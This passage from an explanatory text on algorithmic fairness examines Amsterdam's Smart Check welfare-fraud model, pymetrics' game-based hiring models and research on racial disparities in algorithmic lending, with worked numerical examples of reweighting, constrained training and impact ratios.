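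Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff could see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in its Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case really needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

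The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that staff interpreted this label subjectively. The records also covered only people already chosen for investigation, which is the selective labels problem again. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that over half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients in ordinary practice.

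### The first model and the caseworkers

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

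| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder by the last on Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often mistakes. The same conflict between measures arose in the COMPAS dispute.

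The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that a needless investigation harms the applicant, and that every group should bear an equal portion of that burden. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easy to calculate, because the city needs to check only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged ones were in order.

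However, equal shares do not give equal protection to people who have done nothing wrong. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that was not worth investigating. Dividing the share by the rate in the table gives that proportion, which is 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both shares to 15 per cent, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28 per cent chance of being flagged (0.15/0.53), and a non-Dutch applicant in the same position a 37 per cent chance (0.15/0.40).

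The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, so their bias was the opposite of the model's. Overall, the first model was more biased than the caseworkers. If the city had used it, the burden of wrongful investigations would have grown and shifted to different people.

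### How reweighting works

The team then retrained the model on reweighted data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the method, which leaves every label as it is but makes some records count for more than others. Each record gets this weight, where g is the person's group and y is the label:

weight = P(g)P(y) / P(g,y)

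P(g) is the share of records from that group, P(y) is the share with that label, and P(g,y) is the share with both. The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, so combinations that are rarer than this get weights above 1.

In an invented set of 1,000 records, 600 are from people with a Western nationality and 400 from people with a non-Western one. Investigators found 45 per cent of the Western group and 60 per cent of the non-Western group worth investigating, or 51 per cent overall.

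| Group and label | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

After weighting, 51 per cent of each group is worth investigating, so nationality no longer predicts the label. During training, giving a high score to a non-Western applicant with nothing to investigate counts as 1.23 mistakes, which makes the model less likely to do so. Amsterdam's weights differed from 1 in the same directions as these. The city weighted only by Western and non-Western nationality and did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

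Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on census data, predicting who had a high income. A closely related method, which duplicates or removes borderline records instead of weighting them, cut the difference in selection rates between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent. Reweighting also kept accuracy high, but its overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness was somewhat worse.

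These tests always used held-out records from the same data set, so they could not show what happens when the population changes. Kamiran and Calders also assumed that the finished model should select about the same share of people as the training labels did. That assumption suits a bank with a fixed number of loans, but Smart Check's training labels marked over half of the people as worth investigating.

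Another difficulty is that reweighting aims at a different measure from the one the city had chosen. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, point out that it pushes a model towards equal selection rates by unlinking group from label. For a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, that has group among its inputs, they calculated that reweighting changes the log-odds of each person's predicted risk by the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's own base rate. In the invented example, a Western applicant with a real risk of 50 per cent would get a score of 56 per cent, and a non-Western applicant with the same risk would get 41 per cent. The shift corrects the scores if investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, but makes them less accurate if the labels were sound.

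Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 data sets with sound labels to see whom reweighting harms. Reweighting affects small groups most, because the larger group dominates the overall base rate. When a minority had the higher base rate, the share of its true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase. In a welfare check, those missed cases are people who escape an investigation, so the harm falls mainly on the city.

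### What the correction did to other groups

On the city's test data, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. According to the Algorithm Register entry, it treated people more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The reporters found problems that the city's published account did not mention. The gap in how often a flag was wrong had grown. Full-time parents whose applications had no errors had already been more likely to be flagged than other applicants without errors, and that gap had also widened. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

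One likely reason is that nationality was not an input. The model could lower non-Western applicants' scores only by changing how it treated inputs associated with nationality, and this would affect everyone with the same answers. Suppose that non-Western applicants are more likely to have several registered addresses and that parents are more likely to have received benefits before. Reweighting might lead the model to rely less on addresses and more on past benefits, which would raise parents' scores. Nobody has shown that this happened in Smart Check, but such side effects are common. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) examined methods that correct for one characteristic, such as sex, and found that fairness on another, such as race, got worse in 57.5 per cent of cases on average and in 88.3 per cent with the worst method.

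Newer methods seem to do better. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), five of them worsened bias on the uncorrected characteristic by no more than 5 per cent. But a developer still has to think of a characteristic to check it. The group that was better off to begin with may also lose out. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven methods on tasks with several protected characteristics, and found that they generally raised selection rates for the two least privileged groups and lowered them for the most privileged.

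### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, the register to April to July.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

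The city could not tell whether its caseworkers would have done better than the model with the same applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications. Both accounts may be right, because the register describes staff checking the cases that the model had flagged. Those checks do not show whom caseworkers would have picked without the model, so the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from earlier years.

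The excess of investigations probably arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Lighthouse Reports found that wrongly flagged people outnumbered missed cases by far more than in earlier tests. The training data explains why. Suppose that half of the training records were worth investigating but only 7 per cent of new applications are. The odds are then 1 to 1 in training and 7 to 93 in practice, so the model's odds are about 13 times too high. A score of 0.56 would mean a real chance of only about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are rough, because 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the share with real errors. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, and a larger share of them might have been justified.

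### Why the bias reversed

It is much less clear why the bias reversed. A change in base rates is an obvious possible cause. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out the effects of such a change, assuming that the people with a given label in each group look the same as before and only their number changes. A fixed model then keeps the same false positive and false negative rates in each group, so equalised odds still holds if it held before. Selection rates and precision change, as does the false positive share, which depends on how many people in the group have nothing to investigate.

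The city had therefore picked a measure that can shift even when the model's error rates do not. But such a shift alone does not seem to explain why the gap reversed. In the earlier example, equal shares of 15 per cent required false positive rates of 28 per cent for Dutch applicants and 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. At those rates, if only 7 per cent of each group were worth investigating in practice, the shares would become 26 and 35 per cent, leaving non-Dutch applicants worse off again. With 7 per cent of Dutch applicants worth investigating, the gap would reverse only if more than about 29 per cent of non-Dutch applicants were. So the error rates themselves probably changed.

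There are several ways this could have happened:

- **Different applicants.** The training records covered people who had already come under investigation. Among ordinary applicants, several addresses or a past benefit may say less about errors, and the difference may vary by nationality.
- **Overcorrection.** In one of the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, a decision tree had almost no gap between groups until reweighting created one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Smart Check looked balanced on test data, but the same weights may have been too strong for new applicants.
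- **The staff's judgement.** A flag counts as false only if an employee finds nothing worth investigating. If employees confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch applicants more readily, fewer of those flags would count as mistakes. This would fit the caseworkers' earlier results, which had the same pattern as the pilot's. But human experts also checked the first model's flags and found the opposite gap, so it can't be the whole explanation.
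- **Chance.** Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. A 22 per cent difference would then amount to about 26 extra women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13.

The available data support only limited conclusions about the reweighted model. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. The reporters had to trust these numbers, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. Separate totals for sex and nationality also do not show how the model treated subgroups such as women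 with a non-Western nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might leave such subgroups unprotected.

### Back to the caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and said later that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

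Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. That seems reasonable for adjusting the threshold, which was easy to change, but the team would have been looking for a cause of the reversed bias while real applicants faced investigation. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed the project since 2022. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better weighting of the training data would not address.

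The reporters regard Smart Check as a hard test of responsible AI because the city had consulted experts, published its methods and checked for bias, and still failed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about ending it because the city would return to a process that was also biased. The caseworkers' known bias was against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that had fared worse in the pilot. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether Smart Check or the caseworkers treated them worse.

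The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by the time the reporters published their findings in 2025. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the city listed its existing safeguards: a second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the forms do not ask about religion or origin. Smart Check did not use nationality either, but its first version was still biased against non-Dutch applicants.

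## Game-based hiring tests: training a model to limit group differences

Amsterdam's developers reweighted their training data and then checked whether the model treated groups equally. A developer can also decide in advance how large a difference between groups to allow, then look for the most accurate model within that limit. The American company pymetrics took a similar approach to hiring. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's staff. One team of researchers studied how pymetrics tested its models before release, and another studied how the models treated real applicants.

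### How pymetrics built a model

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the company's process from its source code. Pymetrics built a model for a particular job in five steps:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's successful staff in that job play 12 games, which measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. They are the positive examples.
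2. Pymetrics draws a random sample of earlier players from its database as negative examples.
3. A support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the best boundary between two sets of examples, learns to tell the staff from the others.
4. The software tries different combinations of game measurements, looking for a model that predicts well and has small group differences.
5. Pymetrics tests the model on a separate set of more than 10,000 earlier players who gave their race and sex. It releases the model only if the lowest impact ratio is at least 0.8, both when the top 50 per cent pass and when the top 30 per cent do.

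The finished model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1. It recommends those above 0.5, and the employer will probably reject the rest without reading their applications.

The label is a weak point because the model learns how an employer's staff differ from other people, which may not be how good workers differ from bad ones. For example, if a bank has mostly hired graduates of a few universities, a style of play common among those graduates could raise an applicant's score even if it doesn't help with the job.

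Wilson and colleagues did their audit in summer 2020. Pymetrics funded it through a grant to Northeastern University, paid before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the university team did the testing and wrote up the results. The auditors confirmed that race and sex were not inputs. They also fed the software distorted staff data but could not get a biased model past its checks.

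The audit covered only part of what an applicant might care about. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or whether models stayed within the limit after release. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* draws on early audits of hiring software to argue that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

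### Writing the limit into training

Pymetrics checked for group differences after training each model. To build the limit into the training itself, a developer needs to know the group of everyone in the training data, and employers may not want to share this information about their staff. A developer who has it can use constrained training, which solves this problem:

minimise the share of wrong decisions, subject to |selection rate of Group A − selection rate of Group B| ≤ ε

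Here ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve this problem with a series of ordinary training runs. If the difference exceeds ε after a run, the algorithm adds a penalty for selecting people from the favoured group and a reward for selecting people from the other, then trains again. The penalty keeps rising while the difference exceeds ε, and falls when the difference is smaller.

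Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from each group, and the games sort them into four styles of play.

| Style of play | Group A | Group B | Would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and careful | 40 | 20 | 80% |
| Fast only | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| Careful only | 10 | 30 | 45% |
| Neither | 20 | 40 | 20% |

Without a limit on group differences, the most accurate model recommends everyone whose playing style makes them more likely than not to do the job well, which means all the fast players. To limit the differences, training can add a penalty of d for each person the model recommends from Group A and subtract d for each person it recommends from Group B. A d of 1 counts as much as one wrong decision.

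Recommending all 40 "careful only" players leads to 22 mistakes, and rejecting them leads to 18. But 30 of them are in Group B and 10 are in Group A, so recommending them gives a net discount of 20d. Once d passes 0.2, the discount outweighs the four extra mistakes and the model recommends them. Recommending the "fast only" players avoids eight mistakes but adds a penalty of 20d, so the model stops recommending them once d passes 0.4.

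| Penalty d | Whom the model recommends | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Fast and careful, fast only | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 29% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Everyone except "neither" | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 31% |
| 0.4 to 1.8 | Fast and careful, careful only | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 35% |

None of these models has a gap of exactly 10 percentage points. If the developer allows a gap of that size, Agarwal and colleagues' method chooses at random between the last two models for each applicant. This gives selection rates of 65 and 55 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.85 and 33 per cent wrong decisions. The random choice affects only the "fast only" players, who each have a 50 per cent chance of a recommendation. A developer who finds this hard to defend can use the last model alone and accept 35 per cent wrong decisions.

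Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, including ProPublica's COMPAS records. It generally matched or beat the alternatives, and in most cases it removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census data set, where errors rose the most in relative terms. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, often left a substantial gap. Group-specific thresholds removed the gap but sometimes led to more errors than constrained training did. They also require knowing each new applicant's group, which constrained training does not.

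The method can also limit differences in error rates, but not in precision or calibration, so it can't enforce the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Equal selection rates are a crude target because an employer could achieve them by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Requiring equal error rates would prevent this, but pymetrics could not have tested for them without knowing which of its 10,000 test players would have done the job well.

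### Passing overall and failing job by job

A model that meets a limit on group differences during development may not meet it for new applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, checked this with Pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications, made between December 2018 and December 2022 by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

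Across all applications, every group easily passed the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics' own researchers had found. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
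|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| With adverse impact, before correction | 75 | 136 | 46 | 17 |
| With adverse impact, after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

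The correction accounts for the number of tests, because among hundreds of positions some will show a significant difference by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sets a stricter threshold for significance so that no more than about 5 per cent of the positions it identifies should be false alarms, or about four of the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. The correction removes most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but leaves well over half of those for Black and Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to a regulator, who can choose which employers to investigate.

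An invented example with two positions shows how pooling hides the problem:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position X | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Position Y | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 420 of 750 (56%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 1,160 of 2,000 (58%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 0.90 |

The pooled figures are close to the real ones, and Black applicants send a quarter of their applications to a position that clearly fails the test. Pooling can hide even more when positions favour different groups, because the gaps cancel out. Even so, the official example for New York City's law on auditing hiring software appears to pool data from different positions and employers.

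Race is missing for about 60 per cent of applicants, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers could therefore test only 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. Of these, 82 failed, or about 5 per cent of all 1,746 positions. Bommasani and colleagues expect that complete data would reveal more affected positions and applicants, but the percentage could rise or fall because people who gave their race may differ from those who did not. The four-fifths rule also does not apply outside the United States, where many applicants lived, and London was the most common city in the data.

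The results look worse for combinations of race and sex, which the 2020 audit left out. About 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of this increase comes from the method, because the researchers compared each combination with the most successful one, and the top success rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

### Why the limit did not hold

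If pymetrics followed its own procedure, each of these models had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 before release. Sampling error in the company's test probably explains little of the failure. With roughly 2,000 test players from each racial group, the margin of error on the ratio would be about 0.05 either way, and the gaps among real applicants were much larger. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if Black applicants to the affected positions had succeeded at the most selected group's rate, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points.

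A more likely cause is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the test players. Suppose the employer in the earlier example uses the model that recommends "fast and careful" and "careful only" players. During development, that model selected half of each group. Applicants from Group A play as the Group A test players did, but only 10 per cent of applicants from Group B are "careful only", instead of 30 per cent, and more of them are neither fast nor careful. The unchanged model now recommends 50 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B, an impact ratio of 0.60.

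Wilson and colleagues had anticipated this problem. The test players had earlier applied for other jobs, and the auditors could not confirm that they resembled future applicants. The auditors took some reassurance from Pymetrics' statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Pymetrics may have replaced some of the models behind the 82 positions, but only after those models had scored real applicants.

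The small-group problem also affects constrained training. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for new data typically allows a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from a group, so the margin is about ten times as wide for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000. The guarantee also assumes that new people come from the same population as the training data, which was probably not true of pymetrics' applicants.

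Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the study.

### Whether the models chose better workers

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of job performance, so they could not tell whether the applicants the models recommended would have been better workers than those the models rejected. A low impact ratio does not settle this, because even a selector that makes no mistakes can have a ratio below 0.8 when the groups' base rates differ. But if the games predict job performance poorly, the models rejected many Black and Asian applicants for no good reason.

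The study also does not show how the models compare with human recruiters. The researchers could not see whom recruiters would have chosen from the same applicants without the models, and they did not know how employers used the recommendations in their final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues mention a field experiment on large American employers that found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions, but that figure is not comparable with their 10.6 per cent, because the experiment compared equally qualified invented applicants, while an impact ratio compares everyone who applied. The researchers also could not see how pymetrics developed each model, so they don't know whether the company could have found a less discriminatory model that served the employer as well.

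### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, the same people may be turned down everywhere. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad result counted in every application to its customers during that time. An applicant to two of these customers gets the same score twice only if both use the same model, a condition Lichtenberg omits when making this claim. Just 42 models served more than one employer. More often, employers had different models that gave similar weight to the same games.

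Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent from all four. The average rejection rate was 42 per cent, so independent decisions would have rejected only about 3 per cent from all four (0.42⁴). Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than expected at every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4 per cent of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation.

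To see whether this also happens without a shared vendor, the researchers used the field experiment, which sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 companies. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. With four applications, for example, it was 29 per cent, compared with an expected 33 per cent. The researchers concluded that the extra repeated rejection may be specific to centralised screening.

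The comparison is weakened by the experiment's design, which made all applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and independent recruiters will often reject the same weak ones. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and each employer rejects them 20 per cent of the time, while the other half are weak and each employer rejects them 64 per cent of the time. The average rejection rate is still 42 per cent, but all four employers reject 8.5 per cent of applicants, close to the 10 per cent in the pymetrics data, even without shared software. Some employers in the experiment may also have used algorithms, so it may not give a purely human benchmark.

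Still, a bad result from a shared vendor can hurt a person's chances at many employers. To test how far this goes, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. The researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed that person. Applicants would need to try 25 of these to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. But 84 per cent of people in the data applied to only one position that used pymetrics.

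## Consumer and mortgage lending: searching for a less discriminatory model

The researchers who studied pymetrics could not tell whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well. American lenders face that question directly because regulators have expected them to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller difference between groups. Lending also allows a closer comparison between algorithms and human decision-makers than hiring does, because loan officers and automated lenders compete for the same customers.

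### Mortgages from loan officers and online lenders

If Black borrowers pay higher mortgage rates than white borrowers, the lender may be discriminating, or may know of a risk that researchers cannot see. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by studying loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default. These two government-sponsored companies charge the lender a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same range on both measures pose the same credit risk to the lender, so a difference in their interest rates must come from the lender's pricing strategy.

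In this working paper, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 7.9 basis points higher than other borrowers on home-purchase loans and 3.6 higher on refinancing loans. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points cost about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan.) At FinTech lenders, which rely mainly on algorithms, the gaps were 5.3 and 2.0 basis points. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that there was 40 per cent less discrimination in algorithmic lending than in face-to-face lending.

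The published version does not support that conclusion for the same kind of loan. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, report that FinTech lenders' gaps on these mortgages were similar to other lenders'. Their gaps were smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves borrowers with low credit scores or small deposits. The published version also lowers the estimated cost to minority borrowers from $765 million a year to just over $450 million. Online lending didn't reliably close the gap, possibly because an algorithm, like a loan officer, can learn to charge more to people who rarely shop around or who live where few lenders compete.

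The evidence on approvals has changed too. In the working paper, face-to-face lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants about 6 per cent more often than otherwise similar applicants, and FinTech lenders showed no gap. The researchers called this result preliminary. The published estimate was a gap of 7 to 10 percentage points. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, object that this estimate does not adjust for credit scores and other important risk factors.

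Bhutta and colleagues had confidential records that include those factors and the recommendation of automated underwriting software, which uses neither race nor neighbourhood and which lenders can overrule. In 2018 and 2019 lenders denied about 18 per cent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After adjusting for the software's recommendation and the recorded risk factors, they found that denial rates were 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, and about 1 point higher for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of Boston in 1990 had found a gap of 8 points.

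Even the 2 points may overstate discrimination by lenders. The software recommended approval less often for minority applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded risk factors. Since race was not an input, Bhutta and colleagues infer that the software used other risk factors, such as low savings, that were missing from their data. Inputs that act as proxies for race could also produce this result. The remaining gap was close to zero at the most lenient lenders and larger at strict ones, which also suggests that unrecorded risk factors matter. The 2025 journal version keeps the estimate of 1 to 2 points.

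The researchers found no clear evidence that FinTech lenders had smaller approval gaps. Automation may have little bias left to remove from mortgage approvals, because most of the disparity now comes from the credit scores and debts that both people and software rely on.

### Pandemic loans without credit risk

Automation made a much bigger difference in the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent over $800 billion to small American firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, but the government fixed the terms and guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders had no reason to worry about default. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated business owners' race from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned firms received 26.5 per cent of FinTech lenders' loans,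 6.2 per cent of the four largest banks' loans and 3.3 per cent of small banks' loans.

To test whether Black-owned firms had simply applied to FinTech lenders more often, the researchers used about 280,000 applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent to banks and FinTech lenders almost at random. FinTech lenders showed no racial gap, but at conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan. They were also 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from the programme at all, so they couldn't fully make up for a bank's refusal by borrowing elsewhere.

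Howell and colleagues also followed some smaller banks that handed their loan processing to a software company during the programme. Before automating, these banks made 4.4 per cent of their loans to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks, or 4.3 points after adjusting for the loan's size and the firm's characteristics, including its location. Part of the increase therefore came from making smaller loans and reaching areas with few branches. The researchers attribute some of the rest to less discrimination by staff, because automation had a larger effect in places with more racial hostility, as measured by racist Google searches and similar measures.

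Banks did favour their existing customers, but this did not explain the racial gap among about 170,000 borrowers whose bank statements the researchers could examine. The findings are strong evidence that automation can reduce discrimination, but the software only checked payrolls and paperwork. An ordinary lender also has to predict who will default, so the inequalities in credit data matter again.

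### When better prediction helps some groups less

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from machine learning. The researchers distinguish two ways this can happen, which they call flexibility and triangulation.

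A flexible model can find real differences in risk that a simple formula misses. For example, a formula might give everyone with a certain credit score a 10 per cent risk of default, while a better model might show that the risk is 5 per cent for those with steady incomes and 15 per cent for the rest. If 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants have steady incomes, a larger share of white applicants will benefit, even though the model does not infer anyone's race. With triangulation, the model combines several inputs to estimate an applicant's probable race and adjusts the predicted risk accordingly. Removing those inputs would help if triangulation is causing the disparity, but would discard real information about risk if flexibility is the cause.

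A model can benefit one group less without widening the gap in approvals. Bhutta and colleagues report that the same study found more sophisticated models could slightly reduce disparities in denials. Both results can be true because a new model changes approvals only for people near the lender's cut-off but can change the interest rate for everyone.

Prediction can also fail because the data are less informative about some people. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages and personal characteristics. They compared how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted later default across groups of applicants. Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on (the selective labels problem), they checked whether those applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Measured by AUC,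 the score was 7 to 9 per cent less predictive for minority or low-income applicants.

A hypothetical example shows why this harms good borrowers. Two groups each have 100 applicants, 70 of whom would repay a loan. One group has thick credit files, and a simple high-or-low score classifies 90 per cent of them correctly. The other has thin files, with few past loans or a short history, and the score classifies 70 per cent correctly. The lender approves everyone with a high score.

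| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 63 | 49 |
| Would repay, refused | 7 | 21 |
| Would default, approved | 3 | 9 |
| Would default, refused | 27 | 21 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 84% |

The groups are equally creditworthy, but the lender refuses good borrowers with thin files three times as often as good borrowers with thick files. A stricter lender, who wants at least a 90 per cent chance of repayment, would refuse the whole thin-file group, including the 70 people who would have repaid. A very lenient lender, who accepts a 50 per cent chance, would approve them all. Noise therefore harms good borrowers most when lenders are strict.

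Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and tried giving the disadvantaged groups more weight, using both simple and advanced methods, but neither change meaningfully reduced the difference in accuracy between groups. Sparse credit files, past defaults and a narrow range of accounts explained about half of that difference.

They also built a model of how mortgage lenders decide, and estimated that the noise in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had been wrong to refuse. These estimates come from a simplified model of the lending market, but they suggest that better records would help more than a better algorithm. The problem can also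 perpetuate itself, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one.

### Many models that predict about equally well

A lender still has some choice of model within the limits of the data. Models trained with different inputs or random starting points usually agree on clear cases but differ on borderline ones, so they can be about equally accurate while approving different people. A lender can therefore train several and compare them, as in this invented example.

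| Model | Wrong decisions | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 15.0% | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Candidate 1 | 15.0% | 59% | 49% | 0.83 |
| Candidate 2 | 15.5% | 58% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Candidate 3 | 18.0% | 56% | 55% | 0.98 |

The lender would have trouble explaining why it kept the current model when Candidate 1 is just as accurate. Candidate 3 loses a meaningful amount of accuracy. Most disputes are about models like Candidate 2, which is slightly less accurate and noticeably fairer.

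A more systematic search reverses the constrained training described for hiring. There, the developer looked for the fewest errors within a limit on the group difference. Here, the limit is on the errors:

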